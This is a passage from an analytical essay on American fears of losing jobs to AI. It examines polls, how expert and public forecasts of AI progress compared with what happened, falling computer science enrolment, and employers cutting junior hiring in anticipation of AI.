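The calculation makes four assumptions that aren't quite true: everyone knows the same number of people, losses are spread evenly, people hear about every loss among their acquaintances, and they are right about the cause. Programmers tend to know other programmers, so fewer people would hear about a wave of layoffs at software companies than about the same number spread across the country, and the true rate would have to be higher to produce 27%. It would also have to be higher if people don't hear about most losses. If they hear about one in five, the rate for someone with 300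 acquaintances is 0.5%. But the true rate could be lower if people are wrong about the cause, since some may blame AI for layoffs that had nothing to do with it.

In the poll, 3% of respondents said they had lost a job to AI, but 61% said they knew nobody who had. These answers don't fit a simple model. If 3% of people had lost a job to AI, someone with 300 acquaintances would know nine of them on average, and almost everyone would know at least one. Either people rarely learn why their acquaintances lost a job, or the 3% is too high. It represents only about 32 respondents, so a few careless or mistaken answers would change it considerably.

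A second poll that week, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon reported in Fortune, also found 3%. Dixon asked employed adults whether they had lost a job since 2023 "due to AI, such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks", and another 3% to 4% were unsure. Three percent of 160 million workers would be nearly 5 million people, more than twenty times the number of announced cuts. But Dixon used YouGov's panel of volunteers, and people in both polls may have wrongly blamed AI, so the agreement between the polls is weak evidence for a figure in the millions.

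### What experts and forecasters expected

In 2024, AI experts were less worried than the public about jobs. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences.

| View in 2024 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
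| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts' calm isn't strong evidence that the public was wrong. Experts know how AI systems work, but few of them study what employers do with new technology, and three quarters of them expected to benefit from AI. They were almost twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers, and about three quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers, so the public wasn't more fearful about every job.

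Many researchers also expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one in September 2026. Someone who expects such abilities in the 2050s has little reason to predict large job losses by 2044. Pew surveyed a different group of experts, but if they had similar expectations, their forecast about jobs relied partly on a timetable that has proved too slow.

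*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and was more optimistic about it than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

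Some groups did better. In a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a maths test, and it scored 40.7%, though their forecast for a test of computer hacking was 20 points too low. The evidence that people underestimated AI is strongest for 2026, when progress was fastest.

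Todd adds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. AI therefore improved faster than most people expected without causing the job losses that many expected. This weakens the idea that the public feared for jobs because it overestimated the technology. It also makes Todd's scores weak evidence of whether the fears will come true, since employers may take years to act on what a model can do. If Amodei's forecast ran as late as the slowest company leader's prediction in Todd's comparison, his five years would become fifteen, moving the deadline to 2040.

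### Why people worried early

People may have based their fears on what AI could do. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this reasoning by comparing ChatGPT to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. People on the beach can recognize the danger without waiting to measure the wave. But the comparison assumes that ChatGPT is a similarly reliable warning, which is what the two sides dispute. A sea that suddenly recedes is a well-understood warning, whereas earlier machines that could do people's work seldom led to lasting mass unemployment.

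Workers' fears partly follow what AI can do. Makridis found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to fear losing their jobs to it, and that the gap began to widen in early 2026. The management website People Managing People reported that nearly a third of finance and insurance workers expected technology to eliminate their job within five years, compared with 18% of all workers.

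Other surveys fit this explanation less well. Fortune (2026) reported that 39% of finance and insurance workers strongly agreed that their jobs were safe from cuts, and that such knowledge workers were more confident than people in factories and warehouses. A third of finance workers can be afraid while another 39% feel very safe, so those two figures don't conflict. And factory workers have plenty of reasons other than AI to feel insecure, so general questions about job security are a poor test of this explanation.

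Kemp reports that 23% of employees at organisations using AI said their employer was cutting staff, compared with 16% elsewhere. They were also more likely to say their employer was hiring (34% against 28%). Among organisations with 10,000 or more people, cuts were slightly more common than growth at those that used AI, while growth was much more common at those that didn't. AI may not have caused the cuts, but workers who see colleagues leave in the same year that their employer adopts a new tool have a reason to connect the two.

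Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* attributes the mood partly to alarming headlines and predictions of a job "bloodbath". Axios had published Amodei's forecast. Warnings from company leaders may have added to the worry in 2025 and 2026, but they can't have started it, because job loss was already the most common reason people gave Pew for concern in 2021. In experiments, forecasts of job loss raised worry only modestly. Employers seem gloomier than workers. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Half of Entry-Level Roles to Disappear in Next 5 Years* reports a survey by the staffing company Randstad in which 76% of employers predicted that automation would eliminate at least half of entry-level roles within five years, but only 42% of workers shared that concern.

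Intelligibberish dismisses the leaders' predictions as marketing. Todd's comparison answers this well, at least for predictions about what AI can do, because the leaders' predictions were more accurate than almost anyone else's.

Distrust of the companies is another possible cause. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Banerjee, 2026), published in a journal for high-school students, used data from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. In that survey, 69% of adults were worried that machines and AI would take over many jobs within ten years. The share was 77% among people who were least comfortable with riding in a driverless car and 59% among those who were most comfortable. Banerjee treats this comfort as a sign of trust in AI, but it is a rough one because someone may simply be afraid of crashes.

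Pew's experts are a better test. They distrusted AI companies almost as much as the public did, but the share who were very worried about job losses was less than half as large. Distrust may make people expect companies to keep the gains from AI, but it evidently doesn't make them fear for jobs unless they also expect AI to replace workers.

Banerjee calls the public's anxiety justified, citing the jobs that industrial robots destroyed and Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate. If memories of past job losses were driving the worry, it should be strongest among older people who had lived through factory closures. That was roughly the pattern in 2024, when 76% of people aged 55 to 64 were worried, compared with 60% of those under 30. But the age difference wasn't statistically significant once Banerjee allowed for attitudes to technology, and memory can't explain why, by 2026, adults under 30 had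 become as likely as people in their fifties to expect fewer jobs.

Sceptics such as the magazine Reason, which complained of "AI doomerism", see the worry as little more than another panic over new technology. Some evidence suggests that worry about jobs is part of a wider unease about AI. In October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems, from job losses to killer drones, for *What concerns people about AI?*. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. People who thought they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned.

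In the Generation Lab poll, 71% of young adults were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Workers' fears for their own jobs rose while AI was becoming familiar, although a panic over something new should fade as people get used to it. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, suggested instead that young people were unhappy with the economy in general and that AI was an easy "faceless thing" to blame. Nearly half of them rated the economy as poor.

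These explanations probably apply to different fears. Many people expected the country to lose jobs long before chatbots, so that fear probably comes more from a general unease about machines. The recent rise in workers' fear for their own jobs is easier to explain by what AI can now do and what workers see their employers doing.

### Effects of the worry itself

Fear of losing a job can hurt people who never lose one. Gallup surveys many of the same workers repeatedly, so Makridis could compare each person's answers when they thought they were likely to lose their job with their answers when they didn't. When they were afraid, their burnout was 0.18 standard deviations higher and their job satisfaction 0.19 lower, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. Because each person is compared with themselves, these differences can't be explained by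 fearful people being gloomier by nature, but they could still reflect events that affect both the fear and the other answers, such as a new manager announcing cuts.

Job hunting has increased, but People Managing People notes that few Americans were quitting and concludes that workers felt trapped. With hiring so weak, staying in a job makes sense even for someone who has never thought about AI, so a low quit rate is poor evidence of fear. Better evidence would be people leaving occupations exposed to AI for less exposed ones that pay no better.

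Some workers are preparing to lose their jobs to AI. O'Brien and Sanders describe Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker in Virginia who thinks AI could soon replace him. If it does, he plans to start a business escorting patients between medical appointments, and he has been asking chatbots how to save for retirement. If many people saved more because they feared losing their jobs, their spending would fall and other people could lose work. The effect would probably be small. If the 18% who fear for their jobs cut their spending by 2%, total consumer spending would fall by less than 0.4%, assuming they spend as much as everyone else.

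Learning to use AI is another response, and it may be worthwhile. James and Pendell found that 62% of laid-off workers had used AI at work once a year or less, compared with 50% of people still employed. The difference remained after they allowed for age, education and industry. That doesn't prove that using AI protects a job, because employers may give new tools to the staff they intend to keep.

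The clearest change in behaviour is among students. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while undergraduate enrolment overall rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. The fall over two years was 18%, which implies that the decline accelerated from about 7% in the first year. Graduate enrolment in these fields fell 27% over the same two years, but many graduate students come from abroad, so visa policy may explain part of that.

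Press coverage linked the fall in computer science enrolment to AI, but students also had a weak job market to consider. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) dates the enrolment peak to 2022, and students who started that autumn had chosen their subject before ChatGPT existed. Technology companies then cut staff and hired fewer beginners. A teenager who saw this and chose nursing was responding to the weak job market, whatever had caused it. To separate the two motives, researchers could look at subjects that lead to jobs exposed to AI but where hiring has held up. If enrolment in those subjects is also falling, fear of AI is the more likely cause.

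Even that wouldn't make the choice irrational, because someone who starts a degree in 2026 will look for work in about 2030 and has to guess what AI will be able to do by then. If too many students make the same guess, employers may be short of programmers in 2030, and those who ignored the warnings could do well. Fewer graduates would also mean fewer young programmers in work, which researchers could easily mistake for AI replacing them. But this drop in graduates can't explain the fall in young people's employment up to June 2026, because most of the missing students wouldn't have graduated by then.

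Employers' expectations could have a larger effect, because employers decide whom to hire. In *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026), two thirds of employers said that AI had changed what they look for in entry-level workers. Revelio Labs argues that firms are hiring fewer people for exposed jobs in anticipation of AI, whether or not they have adopted it. If so, the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, and graduates are losing opportunities even at firms that don't yet use AI.

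Revelio's evidence for this is suggestive. Job advertisements for the most exposed occupations have fallen relative to the least exposed since late 2022, mainly at junior levels. Relative to other firms, those that advertised for people to introduce AI increased their total staff by 27%, their senior staff by 31% and their junior staff by 6%, although they were already growing faster beforehand. If using AI were what reduces junior hiring, one would expect their junior staff to have shrunk relative to other firms. But high interest rates could also have reduced advertisements for exposed jobs at firms that had no plans for AI. A direct test would be to ask employers without AI why they had left junior posts unfilled, and then check whether they filled them if the technology disappointed.
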